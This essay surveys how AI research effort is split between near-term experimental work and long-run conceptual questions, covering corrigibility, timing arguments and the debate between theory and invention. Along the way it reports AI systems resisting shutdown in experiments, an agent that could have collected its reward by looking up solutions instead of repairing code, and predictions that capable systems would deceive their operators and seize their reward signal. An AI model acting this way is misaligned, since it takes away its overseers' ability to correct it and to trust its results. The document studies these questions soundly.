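# How AI research effort is divided between near-term capabilities and long-run conceptual questions

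## What counts as near-term work and what counts as conceptual work

People usually sort research on artificial intelligence (AI) by its purpose. Capability research aims to make AI systems perform more tasks, or perform them better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and much of it concerns alignment, the problem of giving a system goals that its designers, or people at large, would want it to have. Conceptual research can serve either purpose. Researchers can't readily check its results by experiment or formal proof, so they must judge them largely by argument. Typical questions are what alignment would consist in, which AI systems have moral status, and which decisions people should hand over to machines.

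Some researchers think the world needs answers to long-run conceptual questions before advanced AI arrives, meaning systems that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. Others would build and measure first. A third group favours delegation, which means leaving a research question for AI systems to answer later. The claim that too few people do conceptual work today underlies this dispute, and it is hard to assess while its terms are loosely defined.

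### A test score and a definition

In *SWE-Master* (2026), Song, Huang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to repair software better. They measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It contains 500 real problems from 12 Python projects, according to *SWE-World* (2026), and the score is the share of problems for which the model's change passes every designated test. These include both tests that the original code failed and tests that it already passed. Training on successful attempts by stronger models raised the model's score from below 10% to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then raised it to 61.4%, or about 307 of the 500 problems.

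*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores a coding agent's unfinished repairs by running the tests while the agent is still at work. The score is the share of broken tests that the agent has fixed so far, minus 0.1 if it has broken anything that used to work, and minus half the share of working tests that it has broken.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction, using a shutdown button as their test case. They wanted a system that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise carries out its task.

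The obvious design gives the system its ordinary payoff while the shutdown button is unpressed and a fixed payoff for shutting down once it is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the fixed payoff is too low or too high. Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. If shutting down is worth 0, the system's expected payoff is 5 if it leaves the button alone, but 9 if it gives up 1 unit of task value to jam the button. If shutting down is worth 100, the expected payoff is 55 if it leaves the button alone and 100 if it provokes the programmers into pressing it. Neither jamming the button nor provoking the programmers raises the payoff if shutting down is worth exactly 10, which Soares and colleagues suggest for the simplest case. None of the proposals they examined demonstrably met all five conditions, and they called the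 problem "wide-open".

By 2023, no algorithm had met all the conditions Soares and colleagues set in 2015, according to *Human Control* (2023). The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is supposed to satisfy four of the five, with an extension for the one about successors. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) limited the problem to specified circumstances and replaced the shutdown button with any request to shut down. He also dropped the condition against causing such requests, since he does not assume that it is bad for a system to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues had included that condition because a system that gains from having the button pressed might do harm to get it pressed. A proof can establish that a method meets the 2015 conditions, but whether those were the right conditions is still in dispute.

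### Checking by experiment, by proof and by argument

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how others evaluate it. In "number go up" domains they ask whether a metric improved, as with the coding model. In normal science they ask vaguer things, such as whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the data, but experiment and mathematics keep constraining the answers. Where neither can do the checking, people are left to think and argue, and this is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. Philosophy, futurism and some political debate are his standard cases. (In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* he treats philosophy as the narrower domain of the two.)

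Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on whether it can be checked, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's work on relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. The classification can also change over time. Work is conceptual if no test is available when someone has to rely on it, and Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI became testable as models improved.

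The criterion puts different parts of *Corrigibility* in different categories. Anyone who knows some algebra can check its theorems, but only argument can show that its five conditions capture what people want from a correctable machine. Engineers call the first task verification, which checks a system against its specification, and the second validation, which checks that the specification describes what one wanted. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* applies both terms to AI.

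A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that it underrates the conceptual work inside normal science. The commenter had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different published figures. Someone who only collected measurements would probably blame messy biology, but the commenter attributed the gap to a false assumption behind one of the measurements. The objection seems right, and it makes the boundary between near-term and conceptual work a matter of degree. A head count of conceptual researchers will therefore miss the conceptual work that experimenters do in passing.

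Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes standards of good work, rather than kinds of work as Carlsmith does. Conceptual rigour is clarity about basic terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigour turns findings into knowledge that others can reproduce, explain and use to make predictions. Operational rigour is reliable performance against a defined standard, measured mainly with benchmarks. AI developers mostly lack the well-understood theory that aeronautical engineers can rely on, and Nguyen argues that operational rigour substitutes for that understanding. It can do so because developers use the same metric to assess a system and to improve it. In *SWE-Master*, for example, passing tests determined both the training reward and the final score.

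Such scores can mislead because a model may have seen the test items in training or learned the wrong thing. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognised cows far more easily against grass than on a beach. Song and colleagues had to disable two commands that would have let their agent look up the real solution in a project's history. So the coding project also raises the conceptual question of whether those 500 tasks represent what people mean by programming. Nguyen nonetheless thinks that progress towards general intelligence currently favours operational rigour, while alignment depends more on the other two, because somebody has to decide what a system must never do and understand whether its objectives will hold outside training.

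*Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divides alignment research by activity. Conceptual research clears up confusions, for example about deception or power-seeking in machines, and looks for approaches to the problems this exposes. Applied research tests those ideas and adapts existing fields such as deep learning. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked where software experiments on entirely new foundations for AI would fall. He suggested two axes instead, one running from current to novel kinds of AI and the other from whiteboard to code. adamShimi replied that the experiments were applied and the rest of the work was conceptual, even if one person did both.

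### Time, purpose and method

Bensinger's axes show that more than one distinction is involved. Work can differ in whether it concerns today's systems or much later ones, whether it serves capability or safety, and whether experiment can settle its questions or only argument is available. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI to come. In explaining why most AI researchers work on the near term, he described long-term AI as speculative and untestable, which combines the distinction about time with the one about method.

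Research on long-run questions is often conceptual, but it can also be empirical. Burns and colleagues' 2023 study, which Carlsmith lists among his examples of empirical work, tested whether weak supervision can draw out the abilities of a stronger model. This question matters mainly for systems more capable than their human supervisors, but the experiment needed only existing models.

Safety work on present systems can be as experimental as any coding project. In a 2026 study that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad doubts that this shows much about catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, and a DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining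 how or why to shut down. The resistance was straightforward to measure, but its implications for later systems are a matter for argument.

Conceptual work can also be urgent and practical. A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, and making one requires someone to combine many experimental findings into a single judgement of risk. Carlsmith counts this task as partly conceptual, and a company with a release due next month faces it too. Conceptual work extends beyond safety as well. Nguyen regards the lack of a workable definition of artificial general intelligence as a bottleneck for building it.

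Dividing work by time horizon also causes problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" in the literature on AI ethics and found that they mix four dimensions: how advanced the systems are, how far ahead their effects fall, how certain the issue is, and how extreme the harm could be. Some authors define "near-term" by one dimension and "long-term" by another, so some questions get overlooked. For example, data-intensive services already in use may be changing privacy norms for a long time to come, but neither camp has much reason to study this because it combines present capabilities with distant effects. People also misread each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's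 argument did not depend on it coming soon.

A long-run question is therefore best defined as one whose answer matters mainly for systems much more advanced than today's, or for AI's lasting effects. This definition sets no requirement for certainty or scale. "Time-sensitive" is a narrower term for questions whose answers lose much of their value if they come after a certain event, here the arrival of advanced AI. The privacy question is long-run, but a late answer could still be useful.

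### Conceptual questions about advanced AI

Researchers have put forward a good many conceptual questions as bearing on the arrival of advanced AI. Among them are these:

- What would alignment consist in? Nguyen notes that it can mean fidelity to the designers' values or benefit to humanity, and choosing a standard takes moral argument.
- What would it mean for a very capable system to accept correction? According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the requirement is paradoxical, since such a system would be accepting constraints that it could overcome.
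- How should a machine make decisions, and how should it reason about mathematical facts that it has not yet worked out? Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put both on MIRI's research agenda.
- What is an agent, and how could anyone tell whether a trained system has goals?
- Which AI systems, if any, have moral status, so that their interests count for their own sake and people could wrong them by deleting or retraining them?
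- Which decisions should people hand over to machines, and at what point should humans stop checking the results?

Each of these questions needs its own argument that answering it after advanced AI arrives would be too late. The question about correction is a special case, because people who could still correct their AI systems would have more room to settle the other questions later.

### Average and marginal value

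In 2021 adamShimi wrote that applied alignment research had completely dwarfed conceptual research in researchers, publications and prestige, whereas seven years earlier MIRI had been pretty much the whole field. A small share doesn't show that conceptual research is neglected, because a small field may be the right size. A field is neglected if the next person to join it would achieve more there than elsewhere. That person's contribution may differ greatly from the field's average, since early arrivals tend to take the most promising problems.

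The value of adding a researcher to a field depends on the field's problems as well as its share of researchers. Suppose the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of its size, V(n) = k ln n, where n is the number of researchers and k reflects how important and soluble the problems are. The next researcher then adds about k/n. If the experimental field is twenty times larger, the next conceptual researcher adds more than the next experimental one only if the conceptual k is above one-twentieth of the experimental k. That threshold is low, but someone who thinks that argument without tests hardly ever settles anything could still put the conceptual k below it.

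Returns need not follow a logarithm. A very small field may lack reviewers and places to publish, as adamShimi complained, and then a newcomer could make the others more productive as well. But serial work, in which research steps must follow one another, does not speed up in proportion to the number of people. The shutdown problem looks at least partly serial, since later authors worked from the 2015 list and from the failures of earlier proposals. If so, ten times as many researchers in 2015 would not have reached the present state of the question ten times sooner, and an early start would have mattered more than the number of researchers.

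## The case for doing conceptual work before advanced AI arrives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that researchers should work urgently on a few theoretical questions and postpone most others. He opened with a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner could have accomplished something important but didn't. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). He expected it to anger his colleagues, but he thought the argument behind it "wise and balanced".

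The argument starts with Bostrom's view that a discovery should be valued by how much earlier it makes an answer available, not by the full worth of the answer. If somebody else would soon have solved the problem, the world has gained little, however hard the problem was. Having an answer slightly sooner can still be worth a great deal if people use it at once. If the answer is useful only for further theory, that theory has to be both important and urgent for the earlier answer to be worth much.

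Bostrom thinks much of pure mathematics and philosophy fails this test, although he grants that some of the questions are worth answering for their own sake. He adds that superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, would outdo today's thinkers on fundamental questions. People could therefore leave the "eternal questions" to these "more competent successors" for a while and work on making such successors more likely to exist. They can't postpone questions about how to keep advanced AI safe in the same way, because the answers may be useless once the systems are running.

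In a footnote, Bostrom limits his advice to marginal changes in effort. He suggests that some of the best minds might move to theoretical problems where a slightly earlier solution makes a difference, but he doesn't want everyone to abandon pure mathematics or philosophy. His case for an early start therefore covers only questions with a deadline, and he is arguing against most conceptual work.

Two rough formulas express the difference. An ordinary result is worth about

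V ≈ t × b,

where t is the number of years by which the discoverer brings it forward and b is the benefit per year of having it. A time-sensitive result is worth about

V ≈ Δp × S,

where Δp is the change in the probability of having the answer before the deadline and S is the stake, meaning how much better things go if people have the answer in time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theorem is worth 2 units a year and a mathematician proves it 30 years before anyone else would have. Her work is worth 60 units. If AI systems will be able to prove the theorem ten years from now, she has brought it forward by only ten years, and the value drops to 20. Now suppose that having a method for making AI systems accept correction is worth 100,000 units, and that one researcher's work raises the chance of having it in time from 30% to 30.1%. That work is worth 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units. But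 if there is only a 10% chance that the question has a deadline, the expected value falls to about 10 units, half the theorem's value. Anyone who uses Bostrom's argument therefore needs a way to tell which questions are time-sensitive.

Häggström noticed an oddity in valuing research by how much sooner it produces a result. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known problem, on the same day. If they worked independently and the proof would otherwise have taken another ten years, each group's work counts as worthless because the other would have delivered the proof anyway, yet together they brought it forward by a decade. The puzzle shrinks if the work is valued before anyone knows whether it will succeed. If each group had an even chance of success, one group alone gives a 50% chance of a proof and both together give 75%, so the second group adds 25 percentage points.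 A newcomer's contribution therefore depends on who else is already working on the problem.

### When to do which kind of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work that could prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The reason he gives for waiting is that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited, she would have had a better idea of what to work on.

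Other considerations favour an early start. Correcting a movement's course does more good the sooner it happens. Skills and political influence gained early can be used for longer. Recruits bring in further recruits, and Ord thought that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also found it quite plausible, though he had no data, that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

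Taken at face value, this was advice against most direct research at the time, including conceptual research. Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the field academic standing or helps it raise money. Conceptual research can plausibly do the first of these and also help set the field's direction, because experimenters need some idea of what alignment is before they can test for it.

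The balance also changes as advanced AI gets closer. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave even odds by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. If a movement grows by 20% a year (an invented rate), an hour of recruiting turns into about a hundred hours after 25 years, but only two and a half after five. Nearsightedness also becomes less of a problem because the systems are nearer. With five years left, Ord's reasoning would favour direct research much more than it did in 2014.

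Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about when risks will arrive favours earlier work, other things being equal. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to come in 5, 15 or 30 years. Research finished in year 4 would be ready in all three cases, while research finished in year 20 would be ready in only one. Toby Ord now wants preparation to begin at once. In a recent interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he recommends a portfolio of work that would be useful whether artificial general intelligence arrives next year or after 2040.

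### Steps that must follow one another

Ord also gave the reason that some research is serial, meaning its steps must be done in order, though he was less sure of this reason for starting early than of his others. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, based an argument on this point in *A note about differential technological development*.

Soares imagines that aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, and completing the other 900 person-years doesn't make up for that. Soares was answering researchers who justify capability research by the alignment progress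 that comes with it.

He expects that many people can share the work of studying how present systems behave, but that work on basic concepts is hard to divide. In the worst case, he thinks, a new generation has to grow up with a half-baked framework before someone understands it well enough to see what is wrong while still young enough to invent a replacement. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics.

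Suppose a question takes six steps of two years each, and each step needs the result of the one before. The whole sequence takes 12 years, however many people work on it. If advanced AI arrives in five years, a group that starts today will have finished two steps and half of the third. To finish in time, it would have had to start seven years ago.

The value of an early start then depends on whether AI systems shorten the steps or only add researchers. If they only add researchers, the remaining three and a half steps take another seven years. If they can complete a step in two months, they can do the whole sequence from scratch in a year, so the five years of human work save only five months.

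Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up technological progress by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. But AI researchers could share their notes instantly and might become much more intelligent, so Trammell doesn't conclude that such limits will necessarily slow progress. He says that hardly anyone has studied how tight they are. The limits could be looser for conceptual work, since an argument doesn't have to wait for an experiment to run, or tighter, if people need years to absorb and criticise a new idea before they can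 rely on it.

There are more direct objections to the serial argument. Ord noted that the business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most, far short of 25. A reader of Soares's note pointed out that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when many people work on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another reader accepted the argument only if success requires a comprehensive theory. If rough alignment techniques are enough for the next systems, those systems could help improve the techniques for their successors, which would be a form of delegation. The serial argument is therefore strongest for someone who already believes that alignment needs new basic concepts, a conceptual claim that can't be tested quickly.

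### Questions beyond alignment

Bostrom and Soares were concerned mainly with keeping control of advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extends the deadline argument to other questions. It argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and aligned AI systems solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

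In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI systems that can replace human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human thought and political institutions would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers would help, but decisions would still be limited by how fast people think and institutions act.

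MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave many problems until later. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, there is limited value in searching for drug candidates by hand today, and they say much the same about preparing for nanotechnology. They argue for acting early in roughly these circumstances:

- The problem arrives before AI systems that could solve it. A small group might seize a country with the help of moderately capable AI, and would then control the more capable systems that came later.
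- An opportunity closes. Two rival states may both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they can agree to share while neither knows who will win. The eventual winner has no such reason to share.
- The work has a long lead time. Treaties take years to negotiate, and people who will have to make decisions need time to learn the background.
- Early work changes the help that people later get from AI: when it becomes available, who has access to it, and whether the advisers flatter their users or challenge them.

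Much of the preparation they recommend isn't conceptual. Spreading data centres across democratic countries and letting civil servants use the best models both take political effort. Their argument most directly supports conceptual research on what AI systems should be aligned with. Suppose a developer tells a system to obey the US Constitution and also to follow the President's orders, and the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional. How confident must the system be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses? An experiment can show what a given system would do, but not what it ought to do. The rights of digital beings raise the same kind of question.

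In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill names six areas: preventing autocracy, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, choosing the character of AI systems, creating a regime of AI rights, and improving AI as an aid to reasoning and coordination. In *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026), he and Moorhouse propose projects that people could set up now. The first is an independent organisation that would test the character of AI systems and hold developers to their own published specifications. The second is to automate "macrostrategy", research on the largest questions about where civilisation is heading, beginning with benchmarks for such research. Someone has to work out what separates good macrostrategy from bad to build these benchmarks, so even a plan to automate conceptual research requires people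 to do some of it first.

### Telling which questions have a deadline

In a comment on Häggström's post, a reader objected that Bostrom's advice helps only if researchers can tell when a result will be needed. Cryptographers first used Fermat's little theorem about four hundred years after its discovery. The Perron–Frobenius theorem was about a century old when Google relied on it, so discovering it fifty years later would have made no difference. The commenter conceded that the need is sometimes obvious, as with new antibiotics. Häggström answered that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty, because they couldn't choose a problem without some judgement of its importance. He is right that they must guess, but that doesn't make their guesses reliable.

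The objection is weaker if one starts from the decisions that governments and companies will face in the next few years and asks what they would need to know. Nobody in Fermat's day could have predicted the uses of his theorem, but these decisions are easier to foresee. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on AI strategy, proposes this procedure ("punt" here means postpone). It presumes that any question about the later stages of AI development can wait unless there is a positive reason, beyond importance and past neglect, to think the question timely.

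The essay gives a rough guess of five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15, until the world has 100 times today's capacity for strategic research. People and machines could then redo a year of today's work in under four days. On this forecast, work done now is worth doing only if it influences something before then or improves the later research.

By this rule, many questions about space governance, AI welfare and the alignment of superintelligent systems should wait, but MacAskill and Moorhouse single out space governance and digital minds for work now. Both sides accept that early work is justified when the opportunity for it will soon pass, so they disagree mostly about facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect states to reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and they note that the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If new rules come that soon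 and last as long, work on space governance needs to be done before they are agreed, but it can probably wait if AI will overturn the rules within a decade.

The strict rule still allows some very abstract work. *Which questions can’t we punt?* recommends a low-effort first attempt at many questions that seem able to wait, in case that judgement is wrong. It also gives high priority to foundational questions, such as what sort of entity an AI system is, because AI systems may learn to do research within a given set of concepts before they can devise good new ones. Better concepts from human researchers would then stay useful for longer. It makes a further exception for questions that may need a long sequence of steps, such as how beings of vastly different abilities could live together well.

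Researchers could instead wait for a signal before starting. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. In *Superintelligence 29*, an online discussion of Bostrom's last chapter, one participant found this somewhat reasonable for technical research, but said that overpopulation on Mars would be obvious, while the moment when safety research becomes feasible might go unnoticed or come too late. The participant suggested that researchers agree in advance on a test for when to begin. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise propose a trigger point for recognising an intelligence explosion, for example when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Such a trigger could work for research that many people can do at once, but it would come too late for the six-step question above unless AI also shortened the steps.

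### The risk of fixing a mistake in place

Early answers can do harm if people act on them and can't reverse the decision. A treaty that lasts 60 years, for example, preserves its errors for that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that present understanding of consciousness, ethics and decision theory is far from mature, and that conceptual breakthroughs could overturn how people think about the other challenges. They also hope that norms for the character of today's AI systems will carry over to superintelligent advisers, but a mistaken norm could carry over just as easily. Soares's history of science suggests a similar danger, since a field built around a bad framework may need a generation to abandon it.

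One reply is to favour early work that keeps decisions open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement, at least a temporary one, against sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System. Countries could sign it without first knowing how to divide up the stars. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 29*, Bostrom wanted people to choose projects that look good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and to search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a seemingly helpful policy to be harmful. A participant in the discussion objected that robustness is no reason to pass over a project with a higher expected value, unless people tend to overestimate how much good their own interventions do. The participant thought such overestimation plausible, and favouring robust projects seems a sensible precaution when nobody can test the arguments involved.

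If nobody does this research, AI companies will still act on answers to some of these questions without having examined them. A company that releases an AI system has in effect decided how the system will treat conflicting instructions, and a company that deletes or retrains its models has acted on some view of their moral status, if only by default. These unexamined answers may be just as hard to change as early answers from research. This argument is much weaker for the question of how to divide distant galaxies, where no one has to act soon.

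An early answer that proves wrong can still be useful if people treat it as provisional. The conditions proposed in 2015 for a correctable AI system gave later researchers something specific to satisfy, revise or reject. In Soares's account, such attempts are a stage in how fields advance, and starting early leaves more time to replace them.

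## The case for building and measuring first

People can replace a mistaken early answer only if they notice what is wrong with it, and many AI researchers think noticing it requires a working system. Some believe that understanding generally comes after invention. Others say that nobody can do useful work on machines that don't exist yet. Some critics of the AI industry care less about building anything than about the harm existing systems already do. People who accept one of these arguments often reject another.

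### Understanding after invention

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods able to use more and more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then the programs stop improving, and somebody overtakes them with search (trying out many possibilities) or learning on a much larger scale.

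The system that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers eventually discarded their hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes.

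Suppose expert knowledge makes a program play as well as a general one running on hardware eight times as fast, but also prevents it from improving on faster hardware. If hardware speed doubles every two years, the general program catches up after six years and then pulls ahead (both figures are invented). A typical research project ends well before that, so Sutton thinks researchers keep choosing the approach that will eventually do worse.

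Sutton argues against building human knowledge into machines, and he doesn't object to asking what machines should do. His lesson still threatens some conceptual research, because if the important systems come from search and learning, a theory of how a well-designed agent would reason may describe machines that nobody builds. But all of his examples had a clear measure of success, such as the result of a game or the accuracy of a transcript. More computation helps researchers find good answers once they have such a measure, though it doesn't help them decide what to measure when the question is which AI systems have moral status.

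In the chess example, too, someone had to see chess as a search problem before anyone could scale up search. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, recall an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but Shannon's description gave programmers an ideal to approximate with shortcuts.

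In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and used their talk to compare machine learning to alchemy. They said practitioners had methods that worked but often couldn't explain why. Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave examples from the telescope to the computer. He thought this happened because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have practical importance.

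LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a solution. Researchers turned instead to methods they could prove theorems about. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else. LeCun was not a neutral historian of neural networks, but if he is right, the demand for theory delayed the field's progress by a decade.

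The two sides were closer than the insult suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that by rigour he and Rahimi meant mainly better experiments, not more mathematics, and that they weren't asking anyone to invent less. He gave the example of gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network by many small corrections. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent works on it, so a method that fits the training data faster may still do worse on new data. Gradient descent then looks special, when people have simply picked designs that suit it. A controlled experiment could reveal this bias, which a contest for the best score would hide. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was one of teaching, and that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that newcomers could follow.

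So the two sides disagreed about how much effort should go into explaining existing systems, and neither was asking for conceptual research. Bownds (2018) quotes LeCun's worry that moving too much effort from new techniques to core understanding could slow innovation and discourage people from using AI. The same post reports a complaint from Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind that a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm beat a benchmark than if it helped explain how the software worked. The insult came up again years later in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, and LeCun again defended the work as genuine engineering.

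AI capabilities have kept rising without a settled theory. In 2026, Song and colleagues made gains in software repair using worked examples, tests to run and a reward for passing them. They did not need a theory of what programming is. The same year, Schlatter and colleagues ran an experiment and learned how often models would obstruct a shutdown.

Results like these support the first half of LeCun's claim, that invention can come before theory, but they don't show that the theory will follow soon enough. A delay does little damage if the failures in the meantime are small and people can learn from them. Soares and Fallenstein accept that application has often come before theory, but argue that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

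### Machines that nobody has seen

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was about what people can usefully work on. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview with the journalist Alexis Madrigal, he imagined a crowded, polluted Mars hundreds of years from now and someone asking how he could not care about the people dying there. He answered that nobody can do anything productive about it yet. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, saw no realistic path from the software he was building to software that turns evil. He also thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation systems had been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than any person could read, yet still translated much worse than people. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported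 that he used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016.

Ng allowed for hundreds or even thousands of years, which now looks too long. The models of 2026 are already far beyond the translators he had in mind. In a comment that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, he cited Yoshua Bengio among the thoughtful researchers who had criticised the hype about superintelligence, and he hoped to end the argument. But by the end of 2023, MIRI was crediting public statements by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton with helping to persuade people to take the risk of extinction seriously.

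Ng could be wrong about the date and still be right that early work is unproductive. Soares and Fallenstein shared his premise, writing that little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would be designed. For that reason, they wanted to work on basic concepts that would probably be useful to later engineers. A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, an online discussion of their plan, doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced capabilities and thought the two had to develop together. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

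We can test this against what Soares and Fallenstein predicted in 2014. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default have incentives to deceive its operators and resist attempts to change or debug it. They also expected a system trained to maximise a reward signal would probably find clever ways to seize control of the signal.

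By 2026 experimenters could count instances of resistance to shutdown, as Schlatter and colleagues did. A mild version of the reward problem appears in ordinary coding work. Song and colleagues disabled commands that would have let their agent collect its reward without repairing anything. Deception is harder to count, because someone has to judge what the system was trying to do.

The early discussion seems to have helped people decide what to look for. The shutdown experiment closely resembles the test case that Soares and colleagues described in 2015, and Thorstad started from their conditions when he reconsidered the problem. The discussion helped much less with the remedy. The DeepMind team eliminated the resistance by explaining the shutdown to the models, and for that they needed the models but apparently none of the theorems. The experiment also doesn't confirm the reasoning of 2014.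 A model might resist because being shut down would frustrate one of its goals, or because it interpreted its instructions as telling it to finish the list of problems. Since an explanation was enough to stop the resistance, a misunderstanding seems to fit better.

Soares and Fallenstein themselves learned from a physical experiment. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein used the case to argue that tests alone are not enough for more intelligent systems, but it also shows how much a small experiment can teach people about a distant problem.

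### Harm that is already happening

Ng's more immediate worry was that AI might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. He said in a 2017 talk that the hype about evil AI was whitewashing this problem (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes a fuller case for putting present harms first. It sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how AI affects people's rights. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously and agrees that future people matter, but it objects to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the sole focus of debate.

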